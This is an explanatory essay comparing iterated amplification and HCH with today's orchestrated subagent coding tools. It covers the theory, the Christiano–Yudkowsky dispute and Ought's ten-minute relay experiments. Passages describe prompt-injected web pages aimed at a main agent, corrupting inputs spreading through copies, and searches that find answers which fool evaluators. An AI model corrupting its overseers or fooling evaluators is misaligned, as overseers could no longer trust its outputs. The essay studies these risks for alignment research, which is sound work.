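# Teams of strong model copies and trees of weak overseers: what orchestrated AI agents can show about iterated amplification

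## Two ways to divide a task among copies

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an artificial intelligence (AI) model on questions that are too hard for any person to answer or check alone. A person works on each question with several copies of the current model, the model learns to give the group's answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the method and tests it on small computational puzzles. Orchestration is a newer practice, now common, of splitting a large job among several running instances of a model and merging their reports. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way.

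Orchestrated agents and iterated amplification both divide a task among copies of a model, and both rely on the group doing better than one copy would. The success of orchestrated agents may therefore be good news for iterated amplification, and their failures bad news, but how far this holds depends on which model is copied and who directs the copies.

A single example illustrates most of the differences. Christiano and colleagues imagine choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI that imitated human experts would reproduce their judgment, which may be far from the best available. An AI that learned to predict long-term results would need data on how transit systems perform, and each new data point takes ten years to collect. The correct answer isn't known, although people can say a good deal about how they would approach the question.

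### The transit question in a tree of people

The purest version of the idea involves no machine learning. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary arrangement that Paul Christiano proposed in 2016 and, as the name suggests, it is defined in terms of itself. In HCH, a person such as a city planner has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would answer it if she had the same machine. Asking the machine a question therefore amounts to asking a copy of herself, who can pass parts of the question to further copies, who can do the same.

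Suppose the planner at the top has 15 minutes, which is too little time to read both proposals in full. She asks one copy how the designs compare in usefulness, another how they compare in total cost, and a third what could go wrong with each. The copy working on usefulness has one more copy identify which groups of riders each design serves badly, another forecast ridership, and another estimate delays and waiting times. The copy forecasting ridership divides that task again into measuring current use, correcting measurement errors, extrapolating the trend and checking capacity at the bottlenecks. This continues until each question is small enough for a person to answer in 15 minutes without asking anyone. At each level, a copy of the planner then combines the answers from below into one answer and passes it up.

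Only some of this combining is arithmetic. In Christiano and colleagues' breakdown, comparing costs leads to the trade-off between money spent now and money spent later. That leads to interest rates, the returns on other uses of the funds, and finally how much people care about the near future over the distant one for its own sake. At the top of the tree, shorter waits for some riders have to be weighed against years of construction outside other people's windows, and in HCH a copy of the planner always does the weighing. The tree is not given a formula for a good transit system, so any standard it applies lies in how she splits the questions and weighs the answers.

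Factored cognition means solving a task by splitting it into parts that workers can do without knowing the whole. The 15 minutes above come from a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research non-profit Ought. In it, you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each as capable and motivated as you are, with 15 minutes by their own clock. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each of these copies has 100 assistants of its own, the tree holds 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 people. Together they put in about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes. Those hours may not be worth as much as 2,500 hours from one person who remembers yesterday's work. Ought set out to study which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach.

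HCH is an ideal limit, because the tree has no bottom level and nobody can copy a planner. It is useful because it precisely describes the judgment a person would reach with unlimited help from copies of herself, which a real procedure might approach. In the basic version, the copies exchange only questions and answers. A stronger variant also lets them message each other directly and write to a shared memory.

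### From the tree to a trained model

Iterated amplification puts copies of a model in the place of the imaginary copies of the planner. Write H for the human expert and X for the model in its current state. Amplify(H, X) is the combined system of H and several copies of X working on one question. A pass of training goes like this:

1. A question Q arrives, such as which of the two transit designs is better. H writes a subquestion Q₁ whose answer would help.
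2. A copy of X answers it with A₁. H reads A₁ and writes Q₂, and so on up to a fixed number of subquestions, k.
3. H combines the answers A₁ to Aₖ into an answer A to the original question.
4. X learns to predict A from Q alone. This is distillation: training one model to give directly the answers that the combined system gives.
5. The improved X answers the subquestions in the next pass.

*Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, explains that people demonstrate how to break a task into simpler ones, whereas in ordinary training they supply labelled data or a reward function. The fourth step can be done by imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications X would instead be trained to maximize a reward derived from the combined system's judgments.

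A person cannot sit through every pass, so the 2018 design includes a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H's part in the work: which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies. H′ then stands in for H in the runs that produce X's training data, while H keeps working through some questions in person so that H′ stays up to date. H′ never has to solve a whole task, and for that reason Christiano and colleagues expect it to need much less data than X. (In their own experiments a hand-written program played the part of H.)

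At the start, X answers at random, so H gets nonsense back from the copies and Amplify(H, X) is no better than H alone. X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer without help. H can then use those answers to work out slightly harder questions, X learns these too, and so on. At each point the group is modestly better than a single X, and X, in the paper's phrase, "chases this moving target".

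The link to HCH is easiest to see if the training runs in separate rounds and every imitation is perfect. Let X₀ reproduce H working alone, and let each Xₙ₊₁ reproduce Amplify(H, Xₙ). Then X₁ answers as H would with k helpers, X₂ answers as H would with k helpers who have k helpers each, and Xₙ reproduces a tree of

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

people. With k = 10 that makes 1,111 people after three rounds and more than a million after six, even though each round asks for only one layer of splitting. If the process ever settles, so that a further round changes nothing, then X = Amplify(H, X). This is the definition of HCH over again: a machine that answers as H would with the help of that machine.

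No real training is that exact, and the finished model does not run the tree anyway. Christiano and colleagues use the decomposition only to generate training data and then discard it. The trained X answers the transit question directly, with no subquestions and no planner, perhaps by "heuristics that treat the problem holistically". They count this as a strength, because dividing an interesting problem into separately solved pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But X has seen only questions and final answers, so an observer who is reassured by the tree's small, legible steps needs a further argument to be reassured about X.

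### The same question under an orchestrator

If a user gives the two transit proposals to a present-day product and asks which is better, one running instance of the model receives the request. This instance is the orchestrator (called a lead, main or root agent in the product guides), which plans the work and delegates parts of it. A subagent is another instance that carries out one delegated part in its own context, which is all the text that the instance can take into account at once.

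The orchestrator drafts a plan and writes a message to each subagent. Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's engineers, who say each message needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The orchestrator might tell one subagent to estimate the construction costs of both designs from comparable projects, return a table, and leave out ridership. That subagent searches the web, reads dozens of pages, runs some calculations and sends back a short report. Others do the same for ridership and for risks. The orchestrator reads the reports, may send one back with a follow-up question, and writes the recommendation. Handing out parts of a task like this, usually in parallel and only one or two levels deep, is called fan-out.

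The transit question suits these products well. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developers' guide from July 2026, lists comparing several proposals among its recommended uses, and its sample code requests a comparison of proposal alpha (six weeks, medium risk) with proposal beta (eight weeks, low risk). Parallel work finishes sooner, and separate contexts keep unrelated lines of work from interfering with one another. OpenAI has in mind tasks that a single agent "would complete sequentially", so the lead could do the whole comparison itself unless the material overflowed its context. The planner at the top of an HCH tree has only 15 minutes, and without helpers she could only guess at the answer.

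In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (documentation as of November 2026). It receives the delegation message and some standing project instructions, but not the earlier conversation or the files that the main instance has read, and it returns only its final report. Subagents can start subagents of their own, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that starts one verifier for each problem it finds. OpenAI's July guide sets no fixed limit on depth, but it recommends three active subagents at a time across the whole tree for most work. In its newer Agents API, a service for developers who build such systems, OpenAI sets the default at six active subagents, all of which share one set of files with the coordinator.

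One feature of Claude Code, the "fork", does not use factored cognition at all. A fork is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation up to that point, so it has as much information about the whole task as its parent does. Anthropic recommends forks when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful. A tree of narrow workers doesn't have this option, even when a subtask needs that much background.

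A team of copies can also divide the work less than it appears to. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "pseudo-orchestration", in which the nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning internally and never produces a breakdown that others could carry out. The paper's remedy is to have a model write an explicit graph of subtasks, which a fixed program then executes. Pseudo-orchestration is possible only because the orchestrator is strong enough to do the work itself. When it happens, a good result from the team may be largely the work of one instance.

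### Identical copies and mixed teams

People use "agent teams" to refer to two arrangements that bear differently on amplification. In one, a team of identical copies, the same model fills every role. OpenAI's July guide describes this kind of team, in which subagents share the model that the developer names in the request. User-defined subagents in Claude Code also work this way by default. Anthropic has used identical copies in research too, where nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 posted their findings to a shared forum.

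A mixed team has a stronger lead and cheaper workers. The research system Willison wrote about used Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, for the subagents. In Claude Code, when the main conversation runs on Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, the built-in code-search subagent runs on Opus for users who connect directly through Anthropic. Codex subagents use the parent's model by default, but OpenAI suggests a faster, cheaper one for light work such as scanning files.

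Mixed teams differ from HCH trees, even though "cheaper workers" may sound like the tree's weak units. Most of a mixed team's ability is in the lead, which makes the plan, judges the reports and writes the answer, whereas all the units in HCH are equally strong. A cheaper model is also different from a capped worker, which is a person or model that an experimenter deliberately limits to a short time, a small input or a low level of skill, to see what organization alone can add. Sonnet 4 was chosen because it costs less, and it was a capable researcher.

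### What the designs share and where they differ

Everything described so far uses copies. HCH copies a person, and iterated amplification copies X. Willison writes in *Subagents* that a coding agent that uses a subagent "effectively dispatches a fresh copy of itself". So an observer who knows only that a system consists of copies can tell very little about which design it follows.

| | HCH and iterated amplification | Present-day orchestrator |
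|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates | A person, or a model that imitates how that person splits and combines | An instance of the workers' own model, or of a stronger one |
| What limits each worker | In HCH, one person's skill and time; in training, what X has learned so far | The size of its context, and the tools and budget it has |
| Depth of the tree | Unlimited in HCH; one layer per training pass, which repetition compounds | Usually one or two layers; three at most by default in Claude Code |
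| Source of the standard | The person's way of splitting questions and weighing answers | The user's request, the model's earlier training, and tests where the task has them |
| Why trust the units | Each one is the person, or has learned only to imitate a group under that person | The developer's earlier training of the model, plus permissions and restricted tools |
| What is left at the end | A model that answers alone | An answer; the model stays as it was |

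Training methods for board games already had a loop much like amplification's, in which a search procedure finds better moves than the current model does and the model learns to predict them. The standard there comes from the rules of the game, which determine who won. Christiano and colleagues say that the main difference in their method is the lack of any such external objective, and that this is why a human has to take part. An orchestrator with a programming task is closer to the board game, because it can run the tests. With the transit question, it has to judge answers by the user's wording and whatever notion of a good answer the model acquired before the session.

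The reasons for trust differ just as much. The case for amplification starts with a person whom others already trust. X first learns to imitate her on easy questions, and later to imitate groups that she coordinates. Christiano and colleagues add that the copies are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so the coordinator does not have to deal with the incentives, politics and conflicting preferences of a human organization. That is the aim of the training, but a trained X might still have other tendencies.

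The design of orchestrators offers no comparable argument for safety, so their makers check what subagents report and limit what they can do. Claude Code scans each subagent's report because the subagent may have read a web page with instructions aimed at the main conversation. It then delivers the report under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user. The subagent that searches code can read files but not edit them. Such precautions make sense for a worker that is capable, has access to real systems and may have taken in harmful content while working.

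### When the workers overtake the coordinator

The table doesn't show that the relative strength of the workers and the coordinator changes during training in iterated amplification. In HCH they are equally strong at every level, by definition.

At the start X is useless and H does all the work. Later X matches H on easy questions. Later still, if the method works, a single copy of X answers better than H could alone, and the group, Amplify(H, X), answers slightly better than X. X trails the group because it learns by imitating it. The method is meant to handle tasks beyond human scale, so X must surpass H to be useful for them.

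Late in training, the transit question goes differently. H asks for a ridership forecast and receives one that no planner could have made, with reasoning that H may only partly follow. H's job is now "coordinating" the copies, and Christiano and colleagues expect H to hand over more and more even of that. A sophisticated X might propose the subquestions and help weigh the considerations, and a final copy of X could write the answer in light of all the others. At that stage the system can look like an orchestrator, because strong copies do the splitting, answering and merging. It differs in that H, or the model H′ that imitates H, is still in charge of the process, and X learned what a good answer is from H's earlier choices.

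Late in amplification, therefore, a weak coordinator directs strong copies. None of the orchestrators above is weaker than the copies it directs. In a team of identical copies, all members are equally strong. A mixed team has its strongest member at the top, which makes it more like the first stages of amplification, when H knows far more than X. The closest match to a weak coordinator in current products is probably the human user, who sets the task and reads the final report but usually does not write the subquestions.

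Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Even a group that does only 10 percent better than a single agent gives X something to learn from, however inefficient the collaboration. They support the assumption by noting that human organizations often outperform individuals. It is easy to accept early in training, because H contributes most of the skill. Late in training, it requires H to get better results from several copies than one copy would get alone, even though H would do the task worse than any of them. This has to hold again each time X improves.

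## What amplification claims, and the theoretical case for and against weak workers

Iterated amplification needs a group of copies to beat one copy, but that alone would not make it work. The group also has to reach high levels of ability, keep good intentions, give judgments worth training on, and pass its ability and intentions to the model that imitates it. These are five separate claims:

- Claim 1, group gain: coordinated copies do better than one copy, by any margin.
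- Claim 2, no low ceiling: capped workers in a large enough tree can match what a strong model can do.
- Claim 3, preserved intentions: a group built from well-intentioned members remains well-intentioned as a whole.
- Claim 4, usable supervision: the combined system's judgment can train a stronger model where no answer key exists.
- Claim 5, faithful distillation: the trained model keeps both the ability and the intentions of the group it imitates.

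An experiment can support one of these claims without bearing on the others. If ten copies of a strong model write better software together than one copy does, that supports claim 1 but not claim 2, because none of the ten copies was capped.

### What a fair test of each claim holds fixed

Claim 1 is Christiano and colleagues' key assumption, and any gain satisfies it, however wasteful the collaboration. The copies can even run one after another. For training purposes, it is therefore fair to compare the group with one ordinary run of the same model, with the same tools and information, even if the group uses far more computing power. That comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from dividing the work, because a single copy might have done as well with ten times as long to think. Testing this requires giving the single copy as much computing power as the whole group.

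An experimenter also has to account for the coordinator's own skill. Paul Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* (2019, first posted in 2016) describes a system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a liter. The system answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together they do better than the system could alone, but the person chose the questions.

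The same essay contains the most exact version of claim 2. Christiano calls any rule for turning inputs into outputs a policy. He writes A⁺ for the policy that people can carry out, within a day, with the help of any number of copies of policy A. A policy C is reachable from A in either of two cases:

- A⁺ is at least as good as C.
- Some policy B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Every policy along the way has to be one that an efficient model, such as a ten-layer neural network, could carry out. Ideally, every such policy would be reachable from a trivial one that does nothing. A low ceiling would be what Christiano calls an obstruction, a division of the policies into a lower and an upper set such that amplifying a policy from the lower set never gives one as good as any in the upper set.

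*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) explains that Christiano aims only for an agent as capable as some known machine learning method that would otherwise produce an unaligned AI, so the tree does not have to match everything a person can do. A fair test of claim 2 therefore compares the tree with an uncapped strong worker and caps everyone in the tree, including the worker at the top. Nobody in the tree may know the answer beforehand or consult an answer key, although the experimenter needs one for scoring. The test also has to vary the size of the tree, because a ceiling shows up only when adding workers stops helping.

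Christiano treats claim 3 as a goal that the design has to achieve. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2018) lists many objections along with Christiano's replies. In one reply, Christiano denies that good parts are enough to make a good whole, and says he hopes to combine weak agents without introducing harmful optimization. Before the members start working together, an experimenter has to establish that they are well-intentioned by testing them on tasks and temptations like those the group will face. Otherwise, bad conduct by the group might come from members that were never trustworthy.

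OpenAI states claim 4 most simply. A person who cannot judge the security of a large computer network may still be able to tell whether one line of a log file is suspicious, and the method combines many such judgments into a training signal for the large task. In a fair test, the trained model is stronger than any single supervisor, and experimenters don't use the answer key in training or in choosing which trained model to keep. They still need a key for scoring, so they tend to use questions with known answers. Christiano and colleagues did this in their puzzle experiments, which they concede "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

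To test claim 5, an experimenter keeps the group the same and compares its answers with the trained model's on new questions, including some unlike the training questions. The experimenter looks for changes in intentions as well as in scores. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must also cover all the subquestions that come up, since the model has to answer those too.

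Yudkowsky doubts that imitation can be close enough. He argues that it would be harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar could not tell from those of the historical master Shusaku than to build one that would beat Shusaku. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible, and relies instead on smarter overseers and on methods for finding the situations in which a model is likely to do harm.

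### Why the workers are weak

Limiting each worker to 15 minutes makes sense only as part of a plan to train a model and trust the result, because anyone who wanted the best possible answer today would let the workers take longer.

A model learns to stand in for people from examples of their work, and short examples are much easier to collect. One person can finish 32 tasks of 15 minutes each in an eight-hour day, but only 12 month-long tasks in a year. Yudkowsky says the simulated people in Christiano's scheme work for a day at most because nobody could gather enough month-long examples.

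Weak workers are also a safer starting point. Christiano wants to begin with agents that do no harmful optimization of their own, and to get ability from combining them.

How much each worker reads affects the system's security. Saunders describes the fear that some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, could corrupt whoever reads it and turn that worker against the system. The corrupted worker could then pass the attack on to other copies, who would be just as vulnerable. An attacker might plant such an input, but a large tree could also come across one by accident. If each worker had a one in 10,000 chance of being corrupted this way, the tree of 10,101 people in Ought's thought experiment would contain at least one corrupted worker about 64 percent of the time.

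### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders noticed that Christiano's writings describe the overseer, who splits the questions and combines the answers, in two different ways. A high-bandwidth overseer, such as the planner in the transit example, has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much of the input and of other copies' replies as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, but she can pass longer material on to other copies without looking at it.

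According to Saunders, Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. Even the larger set corresponds to very short inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Ordinary English is more predictable than that, so Saunders puts the range at roughly 10 to 38 words of typical text. For a picture in 16 shades of gray, the range is 6 to 24 pixels. A subagent that reads dozens of web pages before it reports takes in far more text than this.

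The set of possible inputs is finite, so someone could in principle write down the overseer's response to each one and use the resulting table in place of the overseer. At a minute per entry, a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 830 working years, which a large organization could divide among its staff. A table with 10³⁰ entries would be far too large to write. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge arrangement of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

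People know a lot that they can use but cannot put into words, and they use it when they see a whole task at once. Low-bandwidth overseers lose this advantage, which high-bandwidth overseers keep. A translation would suffer, for instance, if each worker saw only a fragment of the text. With low-bandwidth overseers, people would therefore have to work out explicit methods of reasoning in advance, and the AI would learn those methods. Saunders thinks it would then be inaccurate to say that the AI learns to reason from humans.

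Christiano was more hopeful about recognizing pictures. He had played a few rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows by making simpler and simpler claims. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines bound the left ear and meet at 60 degrees. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of workers could classify the image by working through the same claims from the pixels up.

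If high-bandwidth overseers cannot do a task, low-bandwidth overseers cannot do it either, so a failed experiment with people who read freely for ten or fifteen minutes counts against both versions. If the experiment succeeds, the low-bandwidth version is still unproven, because someone would have to split each worker's job into far smaller pieces. Saunders also warns readers not to mix the two versions when judging the method's prospects. The high-bandwidth version is easier to imagine working, but Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was more likely to be secure at scale, so a reader who combines these two points is counting evidence about different proposals.

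### What a tree of simple steps can compute

Claim 2 has a mathematical argument in its favor. A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, which is computer scientists' usual idealization of work short enough to be practical. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that many of these questions are far beyond any polynomial-time worker, but a tree of such workers can answer them all.

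A typical PSPACE question asks whether a formula like this one is true:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … ∃x₃₉ ∀x₄₀ φ(x₁, x₂, …, x₄₀)

Each of the 40 variables is either true or false, and φ is an ordinary logical condition on them. The symbol ∃ means "there exists a value such that", and ∀ means "for all values". The formula amounts to a game in which one player sets the odd-numbered variables and tries to make φ true, while an opponent sets the even-numbered ones and tries to make it false. It is true if the first player can always win. A tree of workers can find out as follows:

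1. The worker at the top writes two versions of the formula, one with x₁ set to true and one with x₁ set to false, and gives each to a copy.
2. Each copy does the same with x₂, and so on down the tree, one variable per level.
3. At the bottom no variables remain, so each worker checks φ directly and reports the result.
4. On the way up, a worker who split an ∃ answers "true" if at least one of her two copies did. A worker who split a ∀ answers "true" only if both did.

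The number of workers is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴¹ − 1 = 2,199,023,255,551,

or about 2.2 trillion. If each worked for 15 minutes, together they would put in some 63 million years of continuous work. With enough copies to do it all in parallel, the answer would arrive in about ten hours, because the tree is only 41 levels deep.

The same argument works for any number of variables, not just 40. Each additional variable makes the tree one level deeper, and each worker's job grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE question can be translated into a formula of this kind in polynomial time. Polynomial-time workers in a tree of polynomial depth can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE. They can't decide problems outside PSPACE at this depth, because a single computer could work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch.

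Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, prove the corresponding theorem for debate, in which two AIs take turns making statements to a judge. They show that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play solves the problem in polynomially many moves. They mention amplification only briefly, remarking that it matches another definition of PSPACE, "polynomial depth recursion". They expect the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory, and they stress that all their complexity-class arguments are analogies.

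Debate relies on very strong players, while the tree relies on an enormous number of weak ones. A debate over the 40-variable formula takes only 40 moves and one check of φ, because each debater sets the variables on one side and the judge sees a single branch. But the debaters have to choose perfectly, which may require knowing how a trillion other branches would turn out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identifies this as a limitation of the original framework, which assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. In the paper's new protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one who can use exponentially many.

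*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) shows that even deeper trees let the basic version of HCH decide every question in EXP, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time. The workers may trace a computation back through exponentially many steps, so the tree's depth is no longer polynomial.

These results support claim 2 in principle. They rule out the objection that a group cannot solve hard problems if every member does only a small and simple job. But we can learn very little from them about a team of ten, because ten workers can do at most ten times as much as one in the same time, and complexity classes don't depend on constant factors. With the 40-variable formula, each of the ten would have to check φ in about 110 billion cases. Each added variable doubles the work, so ten workers can handle only three more variables than one can.

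The formula is also unusually easy to work with, because its first symbol determines how each worker should split the question and combine the answers. Nobody has such a rule for choosing a transit system. The workers in the proof also never make mistakes, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, accuracy dropped slightly with each additional level because one correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. If PSPACE contains questions that no polynomial-time method can answer, a trained model that responds by itself in a reasonable time cannot match the full tree on all of them.

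A strong model computes its output through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, which people with pencils could in principle carry out. A large enough tree could therefore match the strong model, consistent with claim 2, without anyone in it understanding the question. Nobody would then have a reason to trust the answer. Yudkowsky's main challenge to Christiano was to explain how a tree of weak workers could do very difficult work other than by carrying out such arithmetic.

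### The dispute over Hessian-free optimization

Christiano had raised the difficulty himself in 2016, in *Capability amplification*. He imagined that people who have never encountered calculus, and who each work for a single day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. There may be nothing one of them could read in a day that would make her understand the theory. The understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would somehow have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

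Yudkowsky imagines agents that each live for one day, start out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and are bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes without computing the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian.

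He chose this example because no everyday picture seems to convey the idea. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor for Hessian-free optimization that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, he thought such a person would be very unlikely to come up with it. He ruled out the solution in which the agents blindly execute an intelligent program. In that case they would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer, and their good intentions would not influence what the program did.

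Christiano proposed to settle the disagreement by experiment. He wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to fail, so that they could find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed. Christiano thought he could succeed at some tasks that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization. He did not plan to test the Hessian-free case itself, because machine learning in 2018 was nowhere near developing new algorithms.

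He also answered the calculus example directly. He argued that people can distribute anything they can formalize, because no single person has to hold the whole formal representation. If a theory describes the one thing that satisfies two constraints, a different person can be responsible for each constraint. On this view, intuition is a faster way to reach conclusions that people could also reach by following the formal rules. The answer is convincing for applying existing mathematics, but less so for inventing a method, where somebody first has to see what is worth looking for. Christiano suggested that a tree could replace a flash of insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions, but he acknowledged that the search might turn up a "solution" that fools the workers who evaluate it.

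In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader considered how much depends on how long each worker has to think. The reader thought it plausible that 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could match one scientist who thinks for a year, but believed that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week, even though they would have almost 10,000 weeks between them. Each new scientist first has to absorb what the others have found. If that takes a day or two, a scientist with a week still has time to add something, but one with ten minutes can't even catch up. Another commenter worried that on the most interesting problems, catching up might take the whole week.

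Claim 2 can therefore fail for a simple reason. If a worker has time L and needs time c to catch up, only L − c is left for new thinking. As knowledge accumulates, c grows, and once it reaches L, further workers add nothing. Christiano suggests distributing a theory among many people to keep c small, so that nobody has to catch up on the whole theory. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether people can do this with ideas they have not yet formalized.

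Christiano describes one case in which a tree is certain to fall short. Suppose that a person's brain contains a random function that takes a string of bits, and that the only way to evaluate it is to read her the string at one bit per second. If the whole procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can learn the function's value for a string of N + 1 bits, however many copies of her there are. This limit doesn't matter if the function is arbitrary, but it matters a great deal if the function contains know-how, such as how to make accurate predictions. Skills that people acquire through long practice may be partly like this. Christiano accepts that a tree cannot extract such a skill piece by piece and would have to learn it afresh. He asks whether it would eventually succeed.

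Yudkowsky doubted that too. He imagined a Go-playing network that improves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. If a second network were trained to jump ahead to the first one's later states, it would not get past that point either, because it would have no outside measure of success to learn from. He argued that amplification, similarly, can only bring out ability that the original worker would reach given unlimited time. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he did not consider this a strong objection. He expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

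Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, supports part of this reasoning. In a comment on *Capability amplification*, he is fairly optimistic that a person who thought for a very long time could surpass current human performance. He has illustrated the idea with a person whose thinking time doubles at each round of amplification. After 13 rounds, one day becomes 8,192 days, or more than 22 years, which is long enough to learn most professions from scratch. A tree of 8,192 people who each work for one day puts in the same number of hours, but nobody in it has 22 years of memories. Shah notes that amplification requires more than long deliberation, because the deliberation must also take a particular structured form. When he summarized Yudkowsky's objections, he said the Hessian-free problem was one of the two that worried him most. He had a weak intuition that many important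 tasks do not split up easily, and he hoped that experiments would show whether this was true.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano saw a good chance that people could learn to break a task like Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors", and he expected good demonstrations within one to two years. For hard tasks, the demonstrations would be partial: people would work out some branches of the tree in full and leave the others as stubs, to be expanded only if somebody challenged them. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, Christiano replied that there had been reasonable progress on physics problems, which he considered easier than Yudkowsky's example, but that it had been much slower than he had hoped. He invited the reader to check again in a year, and to count it as further evidence if things did not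 look much better by then.

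## Experiments with workers held to short times or small contexts

The most direct way to test claim 2, that capped workers in a large enough tree can match a strong model, is to give people or models very little time or information and see what they can finish together. Ought first tried this with programmers in the fall of 2018. A success fully supports claim 2 only if the capped workers also decided how to split the task, because an expert or experimenter who supplies a good split has already done part of the thinking.

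### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Ought's relay used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

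The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four. The organizers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem, and they had expected the relay to be considerably slower.

Four out of 40 is weaker evidence against claim 2 than it looks, because most of the problems got little attention. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns of ten minutes, or about seven per problem, so the average problem received 72 minutes of work. A single programmer might have needed that long anyway. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer, so they lasted 50 minutes at most.

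The organizers do not conclude that a relay is much less efficient than the usual way of working. They made no rigorous comparison with solo programmers, and they think players might get better at splitting problems with practice. Their main lesson is only that the relay is "probably less efficient" for inexperienced players on Project Euler problems. They also couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software.

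Individual chains are more informative than the total. In the longest one, 41 players spent almost seven hours on the problem Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code still had a bug when the last player finished. The program had grown too large and complex for a newcomer to find the bug easily in ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was off by 0.00000001. On a third, they quickly built on each other's work and got the answer right.

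One player later reported that some notes ran to ten pages without a clear next step, and that in a few cases reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained job. For one problem about primes, the job was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

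Catching up could thus take a whole turn, as commenters on Yudkowsky's post had feared, but a well-chosen next step cut that time to almost nothing. Some players noticed this, so they labeled their notes to show newcomers what to skip and spent some turns only tidying the document.

A relay is in some ways harder than an HCH tree, because each player inherits everything that earlier players wrote, whereas a worker low in the tree receives one small question. The players were also different people who had not agreed on a procedure in advance. But the relay was easier in that every player could read the original problem, so a fast one could solve it directly.

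### Do people split problems badly?

One participant told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that this is roughly what happened. The participant said that the shared notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work, until eventually someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If this is accurate, even the four successes are poor evidence for claim 2, because one quick programmer did the work. The account is second-hand, though, and the player who remembered the prime-number test had found some handovers useful.

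Wentworth thought that anyone with experience of ordinary companies would have predicted the result. He wrote his criticism as a deliberately one-sided rant and said that his considered opinions were kinder, but the argument deserves an answer. People in companies split up work every day and have strong financial reasons to do it well, yet they often do it badly. Wentworth had seen that a product designer who can program does much better than a designer and an engineer who each know half of what the job requires. He expected that a business owner who knows contract law would likewise do much better at drafting a contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

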